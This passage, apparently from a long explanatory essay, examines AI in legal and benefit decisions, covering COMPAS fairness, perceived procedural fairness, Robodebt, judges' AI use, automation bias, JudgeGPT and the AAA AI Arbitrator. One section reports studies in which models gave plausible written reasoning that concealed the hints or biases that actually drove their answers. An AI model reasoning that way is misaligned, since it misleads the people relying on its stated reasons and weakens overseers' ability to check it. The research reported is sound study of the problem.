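A person in group A who will never reoffend is four times as likely to get the high-risk label as such a person in group B. The designers could instead make the error rates equal, for instance by setting both *F* and *M* at 30%. The label would then be correct for about 70% of the people who got it in group A but only 50% in group B, so a judge who treated it the same way in both groups would be too harsh on group B. The designers could avoid this choice only if the groups had equal base rates or the score were never wrong.

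Better data could have fixed the earlier problem of a machine misreading migrants' work records. This case is different because the score is equally accurate for everyone. But the base rates may be wrong, because COMPAS's critics can measure only arrests and charges. If police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct, the records will exaggerate the difference between the groups.

The same arithmetic applies to human judges, who also face a choice between the two kinds of fairness when they sort defendants into risky and safe. Usually nobody calculates which kind a judge has chosen. The COMPAS dispute is therefore a poor argument for going back to human judgement and a better one for having someone answerable to the public choose which kind of fairness a score should have.

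### Which judgements have a right answer

Court clerks record whether defendants appear, so anyone can count a program's mistakes about released defendants. Which state's law applies under Wyoming's rule is a legal question rather than a recorded fact, but lawyers agree on the answer. Whether Grant Bauserman lied to Michigan's unemployment agency is a fact, but the agency had no list of correct answers to check its system against, so someone had to read his documents. Volokh's proposed test of fact-finding would supply such a list artificially.

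Where no list of correct answers could exist, researchers generally measure how far the machine agrees with people. Cope and colleagues, whom Posner and Saran cite, found that a model's grades for law exams correlated with professors' grades at up to 0.93, where 1 is a perfect correlation. But the grade professors give the first exam in a pile influences the grades they give later, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?* The, article also asks who is making the mistake when a professor and a machine disagree. If a machine graded better than professors, the improvement would lower its score on a test of agreement. Nevada's 90% standard for its appeals tool has the same limitation.

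The warehouse worker's claim raises three kinds of question. Payroll records show whether she earned enough to qualify. Rotas and inspection reports, if someone obtained them, could show whether the night shift was understaffed. Two experienced adjudicators might disagree about whether that was a good enough reason to leave. An agency could count how often a machine answers the first question correctly and, at some expense, the second. For the third, it could count only how often the machine's answer matched one adjudicator's or the other's.

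## Whether a machine can give a hearing, reasons and someone to answer for it

If two experienced adjudicators disagree about whether the warehouse worker had a good reason to leave, nobody can show her that the decision was right. The agency can still listen to her before it decides, tell her why she lost, and name someone who will answer for the decision. Many people think the state owes her all of this even when it decides correctly.

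### A hearing before a machine

People tend to think a human judge is fairer than a machine that follows the same procedure. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports an experiment from September 2020 in which 1,710 Americans read a story about a man who failed to get a refund for a camera, failed to get bail, or got the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The decision-maker was either a human or an algorithm, described as highly competent either way. In some versions the man had a hearing, which with the algorithm meant speaking to a computer that transcribed his words and assessed his credibility and emotions. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the algorithm's procedure 0.47 points less fair on average than the human's. The gap was not significantly larger for the prison sentence than for the camera. In a second experiment, with 5,086 people and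 only the bail story, the gap was 0.58 points.

In the second experiment, a hearing raised the rating by 0.29 points, and a statement that the decision-maker's reasoning was easy to follow raised it by 0.30. Both helped the human and the algorithm by similar amounts, so a human still scored higher than a machine offering the same procedure. But a machine that offered both would score about as well as a human who offered neither. This finding matters for benefit offices, where officials often decide from documents alone and a machine could offer claimants a hearing they don't get now. It is a weaker argument for replacing a judge who already holds hearings and explains the decisions.

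Explanations narrowed the gap much further in a German experiment. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, showed 4,250 people official letters about an application for a daycare place, an application for a master's course, and an asylum seeker's request to move near his sister. Each letter either carried an official's signature or stated that the decision was fully automated. When the letter gave no reasons or only general ones, people rated the automated decision at least 0.47 points lower on a seven-point scale. When it explained how the rules applied to the applicant, or what would have changed the result, the gap fell to about 0.2 points. Explanations may have narrowed the gap less in the American study because participants read only that the reasoning was easy to follow, not what the reasoning was.

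Participants in both experiments judged how somebody else was treated. For *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt asked 1,919 American job seekers which of two hiring systems they would want to be evaluated by. Each person chose eight times, and the researchers varied the systems' features at random.

| Change to the hiring system | Increase in the chance that a job seeker chose it (percentage points) |
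|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% of qualified applicants | 28.5 |
| A human decides, with AI suggesting or screening | 27.2 |
| A rejected applicant can have a human look again | 15.6 |
| An applicant can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
| The applicant gets a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent body audits the system for bias | 6.8 |

Applicants valued an appeal about equally whether the system wrongly rejected 10% or 30% of qualified people. If they wanted an appeal only to reverse mistakes, they should have valued it more at the higher error rate. Wang and colleagues take the result as a sign that people value procedure partly for its own sake, but they mention other explanations. Applicants may have doubted that an appeal would work in a company whose system made so many mistakes. The choices were also hypothetical, and appealing required no time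 or effort from the applicant.

Chen and colleagues tried to find out why people rated the algorithm lower. They estimated that beliefs about its accuracy explained 29% of the gap, beliefs about its thoroughness 27%, and doubts about whether John could voice his arguments only 2%. They suggest that the gap could close as machines prove accurate. These estimates rest on assumptions that nobody can check, and the participants answered before ChatGPT existed. The prediction also looks doubtful because the job seekers in Wang's study saw each system's error rate and still strongly preferred to have a human involved, even when the error rates were the same.

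None of this establishes whether John had a real hearing. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller, whom Chen and colleagues quote, thought adjudication is distinctive because the person affected takes part by presenting "proofs and reasoned arguments". Taking part is meaningless unless a good argument can change the result. A language model can meet this condition to some extent, since it can read the warehouse worker's account, ask what happened when she complained about staffing, and revise its draft in light of her answer. An agency could also test whether its hearings matter by rerunning old cases without the claimants' answers. If the rulings hardly ever changed, the hearings would be a formality. This test wouldn't work on a human judge, who would remember the case.

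Someone who shares Susienka's view would say that the worker still hasn't been heard, because no person listened to her. They would say so even if her answers had won her the case.

### Whether it matters that people feel fairly treated

Research by the psychologist Tom Tyler, which both groups of experimenters cite, suggests that people are more willing to obey authorities whose procedures they consider fair. An accurate system does less good if claimants ignore its letters, so even someone who chooses decision-makers by their results has a reason to care whether people think their procedures are fair.

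It is harder to say whether perceptions matter in themselves. If an experiment found that people considered female judges less fair than male ones, that would not be a reason to keep women from judging. The preference for human judges could be a prejudice too. People's ratings are also easy to influence. Some of the German letters said only that the authority had followed "the applicable regulations", which told the applicant nothing, yet people rated them 0.3 to 0.4 points higher than letters with no reason. An agency that aimed for high ratings could add empty reasons to its letters instead of making fairer decisions.

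However, rejecting female judges wrongs women, whereas preferring a human official probably doesn't wrong a program. And if authority has to come from the people who live under it, their wishes about how it treats them should count for something, even if they can't support those wishes with a theory.

Granting these wishes can still harm other people. Wang's job seekers valued human involvement about as much as a fall in wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%. If an employer had to choose between the two, keeping the human would mean wrongly rejecting 20 more of every 100 qualified applicants, and some of those 20 might have preferred the machine. Letting each applicant choose would respect the preference without exposing everyone to the higher risk of wrongful rejection. Perceived fairness is therefore a reason to offer people a human, but it isn't evidence that the human's procedure is fairer.

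### Reasons that justify and reasons that explain

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the total while another worked out the last digit, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. That method justifies the answer, and anyone can check it, but the model didn't use it to reach 95.

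A letter refusing the warehouse worker's claim can have the same defect. Suppose it says that she never gave her employer a chance to fix the staffing. She can check whether the law requires her to, and if she has two emails in which she complained, she can prove the letter wrong. She can do both without knowing how the program works, so for many purposes a justification is what she needs.

She also needs a true account of how the program reached its decision. If the stated reason was not the real one, she may disprove it and still be refused again for another reason. The real reason may also be something no one would admit in a letter, such as the prejudice against speakers of African American English that researchers found in language models.

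Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text *faithful* if it reflects what actually produced the answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions, preceded by examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models began choosing A even when it was wrong, and gave plausible arguments for it. In another version, the prompt suggested a wrong answer, and the models' accuracy fell by up to 36 percentage points. The researchers reviewed 426 explanations for answers that had been swayed, and only one mentioned what had swayed the model.

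Anthropic's researchers ran a similar test in 2025 on models trained to reason at length. They put hints in questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Stated reasoning was more reliable in experiments at Google DeepMind the same year, where the tasks were too hard for the models to do without writing out the steps. The models in those experiments had difficulty hiding what they were doing.

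Newer models may give more faithful accounts than these did, but the difference between the two results is likely to matter for judging people. A model that needs several written steps to work out how much a claimant earned will probably show them. It needs no written steps to apply a prejudice about the way she writes, so the prejudice can affect the decision without appearing in the reasoning.

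Human judges' written opinions aren't clearly more faithful to their real reasons. In the war crimes experiment, sympathy for the defendant seemed to affect many judges' votes, but no judge mentioned it. In a study that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but said they chose it for its quality, and none mentioned its position. Joseph Hutcheson, an American federal judge, admitted in 1929 that he reached decisions by a hunch and then wrote opinions to justify them.

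Courts mostly put up with this because an opinion has other uses. Other judges can test its arguments, lawyers can rely on it in later cases, and its author will be embarrassed if they decide the next case on the opposite principle. A model's ruling can serve the first two purposes if it is published and the agency follows it. The model won't be embarrassed, so the agency would have to check the model's rulings for consistency.

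One advantage of a machine is that people can experiment on it. An agency could rewrite the worker's statement in standard English, leave the facts alone, and see whether the ruling changes. If it does, the dialect affected the ruling, even if the letter gives other reasons. This is better evidence than a judge's sincere denial. But the worker can't run the experiment herself unless she has access to the model and its instructions. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) argues that when an AI's output supports a judicial decision, the parties should be able to challenge how it was produced, including the prompt and the choice of model. Abiri accepts that explaining every output may be impossible, and suggests substitutes such as published principles, short letters in plain language when much is at stake, and a predictable way to get a second look. Those substitutes would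 help people understand how an agency intends to decide, but only an experiment would reveal that the model was deciding differently.

### The responsibility gap

If the program did refuse her because of her dialect, it is not obvious who should answer for that. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described this problem in 2004. People normally hold a machine's maker or user responsible for what it does because that person could have predicted and controlled it. But a system that learns from data may do things its makers could not predict and its users could not prevent, so it seems unfair to blame either. Blaming the machine is pointless if it is not a moral agent. The result is a *responsibility gap*, in which someone has been harmed and nobody deserves the blame. Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007.

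One reply is Moor's view that the people who use a computer are always responsible for its decisions. They don't have to foresee a particular mistake to be responsible for it. An agency that lets a machine decide 10,000 claims, knowing that it will wrongly refuse about 480 people, has chosen to accept those refusals even though it can't tell in advance who those people will be. This argument is strong against an agency that never tested its system, but weaker against one that tested carefully and found that the machine made fewer mistakes than its officials. That agency may have done nothing wrong, which would leave the refused claimants with nobody to blame. But the same is true when a careful surgeon's patient dies, and people don't usually think that medicine has a responsibility gap.

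The philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a senior person should accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. A minister could do this for a benefits system, and ministers in some countries are already supposed to answer for mistakes they knew nothing about. But the volunteer could become a scapegoat while the people who made the bad choices keep their jobs. Danaher, who warned about rule by algorithm, has argued that some responsibility gaps are welcome because they spare people the guilt of making tragic choices, such as which patient gets the only available treatment. Pope Leo would object to sparing people that guilt, at least when they are leaders who order killings.

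The gap also matters less when a wronged person wants something other than punishment, which depends on finding someone who deserves it. Grant Bauserman wanted his money back, an explanation, and presumably some assurance that the system would not do the same to others. The law can require an agency to provide all of these without proof that anyone was to blame.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that people can find it nearly impossible to hold anyone to account even when the machine's behaviour is completely predictable. The scheme ran from 2015 to November 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. People on benefits reported their income every fortnight, while the tax office had only their annual income. A computer compared the two and, if they didn't match, sent the person a request to explain the difference. If the person did not reply or could not produce the evidence, the computer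 spread the year's income evenly over 26 fortnights and calculated a debt.

Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost her job, and correctly reported no income for the 13 fortnights she spent on benefits. Her annual income was A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would count A$1,000 as unreported income in each of those 13 fortnights. If the benefit fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned, the system would calculate a debt of A$6,500, although she owed nothing.

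Before the scheme, staff investigated about 20,000 such mismatches a year, often by contacting employers. The automated system sent up to 20,000 letters a week and left recipients to prove they did not owe the money. Some had to find payslips several years old from employers that no longer existed. The government added a 10% penalty to many debts, hired debt collectors and seized tax refunds. Deanna Amato, who had moved house and missed the letters, found out about her supposed debt when the government took her refund of about A$1,700.

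Some of the people who appealed won. From 2017, members of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals ruled that an average could not prove what somebody had earned in a particular fortnight. The department accepted these rulings in the individual cases and did not appeal. Because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, few other people heard about them, and the department went on averaging. This supports Huq's warning that an appeal may help one person without fixing the system. But another individual claim, Amato's, led the government to concede in the Federal Court in November 2019 that her debt had no legal basis.

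In 2021 the Federal Court approved the settlement of a class action and found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government refunded the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid an additional A$112 million. In 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. A royal commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". Two mothers told the commission that their sons had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

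Most of the fault was human. The program did what its designers intended, and its mistakes were easy to predict because it spread a year's income evenly over 26 fortnights. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the law did not allow debts to be based on averaged income, but the proposal that went to the Cabinet left this out. The commission found that Scott Morrison, who took the proposal to the Cabinet as minister and later became prime minister, had allowed the Cabinet to be misled, which he denies. In 2018 an outside law firm also concluded, in a draft, that the practice was unlawful, but the department never asked for a final version.

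Automation still greatly increased the damage. Officials had sometimes averaged incomes before Robodebt, but at 20,000 investigations a year they would have needed more than two decades to reach 433,000 people. They would also have spoken to employers and claimants, and might have noticed that the debts were false.

Australian law already treated a program's decision as the decision of the head of the department, so every debt was formally a person's decision. This did very little for the people who received the letters. Ministers, two departments, lawyers and a tribunal each dealt with part of the scheme, and nobody took responsibility for the whole. The compensation came from public funds, and in 2024 an official investigation found that 12 current and former public servants had broken their code of conduct a total of 97 times.

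### A judge accused of letting AI decide

Courts are beginning to face the same problem, since judges now use AI themselves. Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?* (2026) reports that 60% of 112 judges surveyed by Northwestern University researchers had used at least one AI tool, and just over 22% used one weekly or daily.

T. Matthew Phillips, a California lawyer, accused a Nevada family judge, Mari Parlade, of letting AI decide his case. Parlade had rejected five of his motions together because they lacked a heading that the local rules require. Phillips replied that the heading was there, but not in capital letters. According to Yona's *No Can Sue*, he thought that only a machine would have missed it, and that Parlade would have noticed it if she had looked. He sued her in federal court, arguing that a judge who hands the whole decision to AI has not performed a judicial act and so loses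 the immunity that normally protects judges from lawsuits.

The court dismissed the case on 12 August 2026. *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge’s Decision Was “Wholly” Made* (Berman, 2026) quotes its opinion at length. Judges are immune even when they act maliciously or exceed their authority, unless they had no jurisdiction at all or the act was not judicial. The court's test for a judicial act covered what kind of act it was, where it took place, and whether it concerned a case before the judge, but not whether a human had done any thinking. "Issuing a judicial ruling is clearly a normal judicial function," the court wrote.

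By contrast, the State Bar of Michigan reports that a federal appeals court refused, at an early stage of another case, to give a Michigan judge immunity over his treatment of a teenager visiting his courtroom on a vocational programme. The judge had acted in person, but dealing with a visitor was not plausibly part of deciding a case.

The Nevada court ruled narrowly, without deciding whether Parlade had used AI or whether judges may do so. Berman points out that nothing in the decision supports the accusation. Phillips was also a poor plaintiff to test the question. This was at least his tenth federal lawsuit over alleged misconduct connected with state courts, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada's *Order to Show Cause* (2025). Still, the court's reasoning implies that a judge who let a machine decide everything would be as protected from lawsuits as one who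 deliberated carefully.

People could not sue judges for bad rulings before AI either, so this is less alarming than it may seem. Judges have immunity so that they can decide cases without fearing the losing side, which is supposed to appeal instead. Appeals can catch AI's mistakes. A Georgia appeal court overturned an order that relied on nonexistent cases, according to ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI*. Judges may also have to explain themselves in public. Two federal judges withdrew rulings that contained AI-made errors, and gave their reasons after a senator wrote to them, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a law blog. One of them, Judge Wingate, said that a clerk had used an AI tool to help draft a ruling, which the court published before anyone had checked it.

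An appeal could have restored Phillips's motions without anyone finding out whether a machine had rejected them. But if a machine was rejecting motions over capital letters, it would do the same to other litigants, many of whom have no lawyer and would never appeal.

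## Whether human review keeps the decision in human hands

In April 2026 a Quebec court considered a question that the Nevada court had not asked about Phillips's motions, which was whether a human had given the case any thought. Michel Jeanniot, an arbitrator (a private judge whose ruling binds both sides), had dismissed a medical clinic's claim for C$1,225,000 after the other side argued that it came too late. An AI tool had invented every legal authority he cited. According to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026), the court annulled his award because he had improperly delegated his power to decide.

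Jeanniot said instead that he had written the award himself and then asked the tool for more authorities, which he did not check. If so, he made the decision and the tool only supplied false support for it. The court accepted that arbitrators may use AI much as they use a law clerk, but held that they must remain responsible for the reasoning.

The invented cases revealed the arbitrator's reliance on AI. Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could detect overreliance on AI without such obvious mistakes. The arbitrator would still have signed the award if the citations had been real and the conclusion wrong.

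Many agencies and courts let a machine propose a decision but leave the final decision to a person, as Nevada does with unemployment appeals. This is a form of *human oversight*, which covers any arrangement by which people monitor, correct or overrule a machine's decisions. It is meant to speed up the agency's work, give the claimant a human decision-maker, and make someone answerable for the result. Whether it does so depends on what the person does when the machine is wrong.

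### Why reviewers miss mistakes

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), using a simulated flight task. Some participants had a computer aid that alerted them to events, and others had only the instruments. Participants with the aid missed about 40% of the events it failed to flag, although the instruments showed them. Participants without the aid missed about 3% of the same events.

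Experts can also be swayed by wrong suggestions from an AI. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), a study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, had 27 radiologists classify breast scans with the help of suggestions presented as coming from an AI. The radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, the least experienced classified 20% correctly and the most experienced 46%.

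Checking a tool that is nearly always right takes effort and rarely turns up a mistake, so a reviewer who stops checking closely isn't simply lazy. People are also bad at finding things they seldom see. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people searching cluttered images for a tool missed it 7% of the time when half the images contained one, but 30% of the time when only one in a hundred did. A better machine may therefore make its reviewers worse at spotting the mistakes that remain, which is a reason not to rely on them. It isn't a reason to prefer a worse machine, because fewer mistakes would still get through in total with the better one.

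The software may also determine which cases the reviewer sees. Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, gives the example of social networks, where software chooses which posts to flag and removes some before any moderator looks. Britain's fraud model has a similar effect because staff review only the high-scoring claims. They can clear an honest claimant, but they never see a fraudulent claim that scored low.

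Time pressure weakens human review further. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests over two months after a computer flagged them. It reported that the doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is too little time to read a medical file. Cigna disputed the report's account of its process.

Reviewers may also lose the skill that qualifies them to review. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found growths in 28% of colonoscopies in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22% of those they did without AI in the three months after. The patients may have differed between the two periods, so the study doesn't prove that AI caused the decline. If it did, the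 doctors lost skill within months, much faster than the agency in the earlier example, which forgot how to decide claims over fifteen years.

### When reviewers make things worse

A reviewer can also introduce an error into a correct draft. Suppose a tool drafts 1,000 rulings and 100 are wrong, an error rate Nevada's contract would allow. A referee corrects 40 of the wrong rulings but makes 45 of the 900 correct ones (5%) wrong. The office then issues 105 wrong rulings, five more than it would have without review.

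In general, let *e* be the share of the machine's drafts that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong drafts that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of right drafts that the reviewer spoils. Review reduces the number of mistakes only if

*c* × *e* > *w* × (1 − *e*).

When 10% of drafts are wrong, review reduces errors only if the reviewer corrects wrong drafts at more than nine times the rate at which they spoil right ones. When 1% are wrong, the rate has to be more than 99 times as high, so a reviewer who spoils 1% of right drafts would have to correct more than 99% of wrong ones.

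Many reviewers make worse decisions when they overrule an algorithm's predictions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. When they did, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and 10% did better. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 companies that used a job test and found that managers who overruled it more often ended up with worse hires on average. In the Wisconsin bail trial, seeing a risk score did not make judges more accurate.

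Reviewers did better in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Software gives each report a risk score, and for a time a technical fault made some scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, found that the workers were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

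The call workers could compare the score with the caller's account and the family's records. A bail judge who overrides a forecast often has only their own guess to compare it with. This fits the earlier reply to Huq that review is likely to be most useful where the reviewer can check a draft against evidence.

### The JudgeGPT trial in Pakistan

Pakistan has fewer than two judges for every 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a nationwide experiment with JudgeGPT, an assistant the researchers built for Pakistan's trial courts. JudgeGPT uses OpenAI's GPT-4 models, searches about 128,000 court rulings and 943 statutes, and cites the passages it finds. The researchers randomly assigned 1,559 judges in 118 courts, about half the country's trial judges, to three groups.

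| What the judges received | Judges | Extra logins per judge | Extra prompts per judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeGPT and training in how to use it | 1,197 | 56 | 212 |
| JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law | 180 | 10 | 25 |
| The general course only | 182 | | |

The training consisted of six evening lectures with practical assignments and included a warning to check for invented citations. Without the training, judges made little use of the tool.

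Courts with more trained judges resolved more cases. In the median district, about 20% of the judges had received JudgeGPT with training. That district resolved an estimated 1,848 more cases a year than a district with none, which is 6.3% of the average. Appeals fell by less than 1% of their usual rate of about 19 per 1,000 resolved cases, though the evidence for any fall is weak.

The 6.3% comes from comparing districts by the share of their judges who were in the first wave of training, in March 2024. It is not a comparison of the three groups, because Pakistan publishes these records by district and the latest cover 2024, before the two smaller groups had started their courses. Judges had volunteered for the programme, so each district's share depends partly on how many signed up, not only on the random draw. The districts did look similar before the training, which is some reassurance.

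The effect is still surprisingly large. If a fifth of the judges produced the whole 6.3%, each of them must have resolved nearly a third more cases. Yet trained judges sent the tool only a little over 200 prompts each in their first 40 weeks of using it, while at the average rate of 115 cases a month they would have decided about 1,000. Something besides JudgeGPT may account for part of the increase.

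In nearly 60% of the prompts in the chat logs, judges sought information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, they asked the tool to carry out something they had apparently already decided, for instance by wording an order. In another fifth, they handed over part of the judging by asking for the right decision, the reasoning, or an opinion written with little input from them. Training led judges to use the tool more for improving and summarising text and less for open legal questions, where a wrong answer is harder to spot.

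Mehmood and colleagues conclude that judges did not use JudgeGPT as an autonomous decision-maker. That is fair for most prompts, but a fifth of the 212 prompts per trained judge, or about 40, asked it to do part of the judging. We can't tell from the logs whether a judge adopted the answer, argued with it or ignored it.

The trial also did not test whether judges notice when the tool is wrong, since nobody planted mistakes or compared the rulings with correct answers. Appeals are a poor substitute because many people who wrongly lose never appeal, and it may take years to learn how many decisions higher courts reverse. The researchers also had a language model compare opinions that the same judge wrote before and after the trial began. It rated the later ones better 59% of the time for trained judges and 42% for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers agreed with the model's comparisons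 about as often as with each other, so the comparisons probably measured something real, but a well-argued opinion can still reach the wrong result.

The trial is also weak evidence about Nevada's arrangement, because a Pakistani judge had to decide to consult JudgeGPT and think of a question, whereas Nevada's referee starts from a finished ruling.

### An arbitrator that drafts the award

The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that runs private dispute resolution, has gone further. In November 2025 it launched an "AI Arbitrator" for construction disputes between two parties that need no live witnesses. The system learned from more than 1,500 past awards. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) and the description on its website, a case goes through these steps:

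1. The claimant pays $2,500, and both sides agree to let the AI make a preliminary decision that a human will review. If the other side refuses, the case can't go ahead on these terms.
2. Each side submits its arguments, evidence and legal authorities, with ten business days for each round.
3. The AI summarises the submissions. The parties check the summaries and can comment on them for the human arbitrator.
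4. The AI chooses the human arbitrator from the association's list. A party can object, for example on grounds of bias.
5. The AI identifies and analyses the main issues, with feedback from the arbitrator, and drafts an award.
6. The arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites the draft and signs it. The award is due within five business days of the parties' deadline for comments.

The parties' check in the third step is a strength because they know the case best and have good reason to object if the summary leaves something out. If Nevada gave the warehouse worker a summary that left out her complaints about staffing, she would notice at once.

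But the parties' check ends before the AI analyzes the issues. According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page, they see neither that analysis nor the AI's draft award, only the signed version, so they can't tell whether the arbitrator rewrote the draft or signed it unread. The page also says the tool "does not make case decisions on its own", while the rules have the parties consent to its preliminary decision. Both descriptions can be accurate, because who decides the case depends on what the arbitrator does in the last two steps. In *AI Arbitration*, Gorer (2026) worries that arbitrators will drift from reasoning about a case to validating somebody else's reasoning.

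The system has little track record. It had not issued any awards by March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). The association has since opened it to commercial disputes.

The American Arbitration Association advertises that cases finish 20–25% faster and cost 35–45% less, but these figures are its own projections and don't measure whether the awards are right. Its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* gave almost the same figures in October 2025, before the launch, and attributed them to "early testing". The association has also projected 30 to 45 days to an award instead of 60 to 75, according to Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026). That is a cut of 40–50%, about twice the advertised one.

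### What a review requirement can hide

Some critics think requiring human review can do more harm than having no such rule. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore legitimise faulty systems without controlling them. An agency that might otherwise have had to defend a doubtful tool can instead point to the official who signs off its results.

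Clyde similarly complains that companies can satisfy a legal demand for human involvement by setting up a review department instead of reconsidering the system. The reviewers then take responsibility for decisions while following strict instructions they did not write. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The American Arbitration Association's arbitrators have much more power than these reviewers, since they can rewrite the whole award, but the association also makes them responsible for catching the AI's mistakes.

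Concern about appearances can also encourage human review in name only. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* reports that a US appeals court wrote in February 2026 that the public must not "perceive that federal judges outsource our judgment to AI tools". A judge's signature can prevent that perception even if the judge has not read the draft.

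Clyde also argues that automation would be unnecessary if there were enough reviewers to justify every decision as their own. Mondaq's *The AAA-ICDR's AI Arbitrator* raises the same difficulty about how arbitrators can police the tool and still save time. Nevada estimates that rulings used to take a referee from ten minutes to three hours, and that they take 15 to 35 minutes with the tool and the human check. The tool therefore saves time only on the longer rulings, which probably have the most evidence to check.

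Clyde's argument goes too far, because checking work can be quicker than doing it. If a draft gives a page reference for every fact, a referee can confirm each one without searching the file. This check is much less useful for finding what the draft left out.

The critics are right to distrust review that nobody has tested, but requiring review also gives someone the power to overrule the system. Catherine Taylor got the mistake about her corrected because one person looked into it, and Allegheny's call workers ignored scores that made no sense. Green would require agencies to show that their proposed oversight works before they adopt a system. That seems better than abandoning review or assuming it works.

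### When review is real

Reviewers need enough time to read the file, and an office can measure how much by timing them as they decide some cases from scratch. If a file takes an hour to read and the average review lasts four minutes, the reviewers aren't reading all of it. Someone also has to pay for the reviewers' time. The $2,500 that a claimant pays for AI-led arbitration covers both the association's fees and the arbitrator's pay, which limits how long the arbitrator can spend reading.

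Reviewers need information that did not come from the machine, including the original evidence and any objections from the people affected. It would also help if they sometimes reached a provisional view before seeing the machine's draft, since a draft influences what its reader looks for. They need practice as well as training to be competent. If adjudicators kept deciding a random 5% of claims by themselves, as suggested earlier, they would stay in practice and form some judgments without a draft.

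Reviewers must also be able to refuse a draft without suffering for it. A referee who has to clear thirty cases a day, or explain every disagreement to a supervisor, has a reason to approve the draft. In the association's system, the AI selects the arbitrator who will check its work, and the rules give no criteria for the choice. An arbitrator who rewrote every draft would wipe out the savings the association advertises. Nothing suggests the system avoids such arbitrators, but the association should be able to show that it doesn't.

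Checking whether human review keeps the decision in human hands requires a record of how often reviewers reject the AI's decision. The law firm Travers Smith suggests that parties would want to know whether human review had confirmed or overturned the AI's decision in each case. Totals would also be useful. If one in ten of Nevada's AI drafts is wrong, referees who read carefully should change about 100 in every 1,000. If they change only ten, either the tool is far more accurate than its contract requires or the referees are missing most of its mistakes.

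The record of reviewers' decisions can't by itself show whether they catch the AI's mistakes. Airports face the same problem with baggage screeners, and test them by inserting images of weapons into the X-ray pictures of real bags. An agency could mix deliberately wrong draft decisions in with the real ones, count how many its reviewers caught, and withdraw any they missed before they took effect. It would also have to recheck a sample of the drafts its reviewers rejected, because some will have been right.

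Review of this kind is expensive, and an agency under pressure may keep only the official's signature. It would then, in effect, be letting the machine decide. It would do better to tell people so, as New Zealand does when a machine has decided about their benefit, and to defend the system as an automated one.

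## Where laws and institutions have drawn the line

Many governments have promised people a human decision-maker, but they don't agree on what that means. *The right to human decision*, a survey for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports that the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay have all endorsed such a right. Together with others, these bodies have jurisdiction over most of the world's population. But many of the endorsements are in ethics guidelines. The endorsements also cover three different rights: to contest a machine's decision before a human, to opt out of machine decisions, and to exclude machines from certain decisions. Some binding laws exclude machines entirely, while others only require that people be told a machine was involved.

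### Decisions reserved to humans

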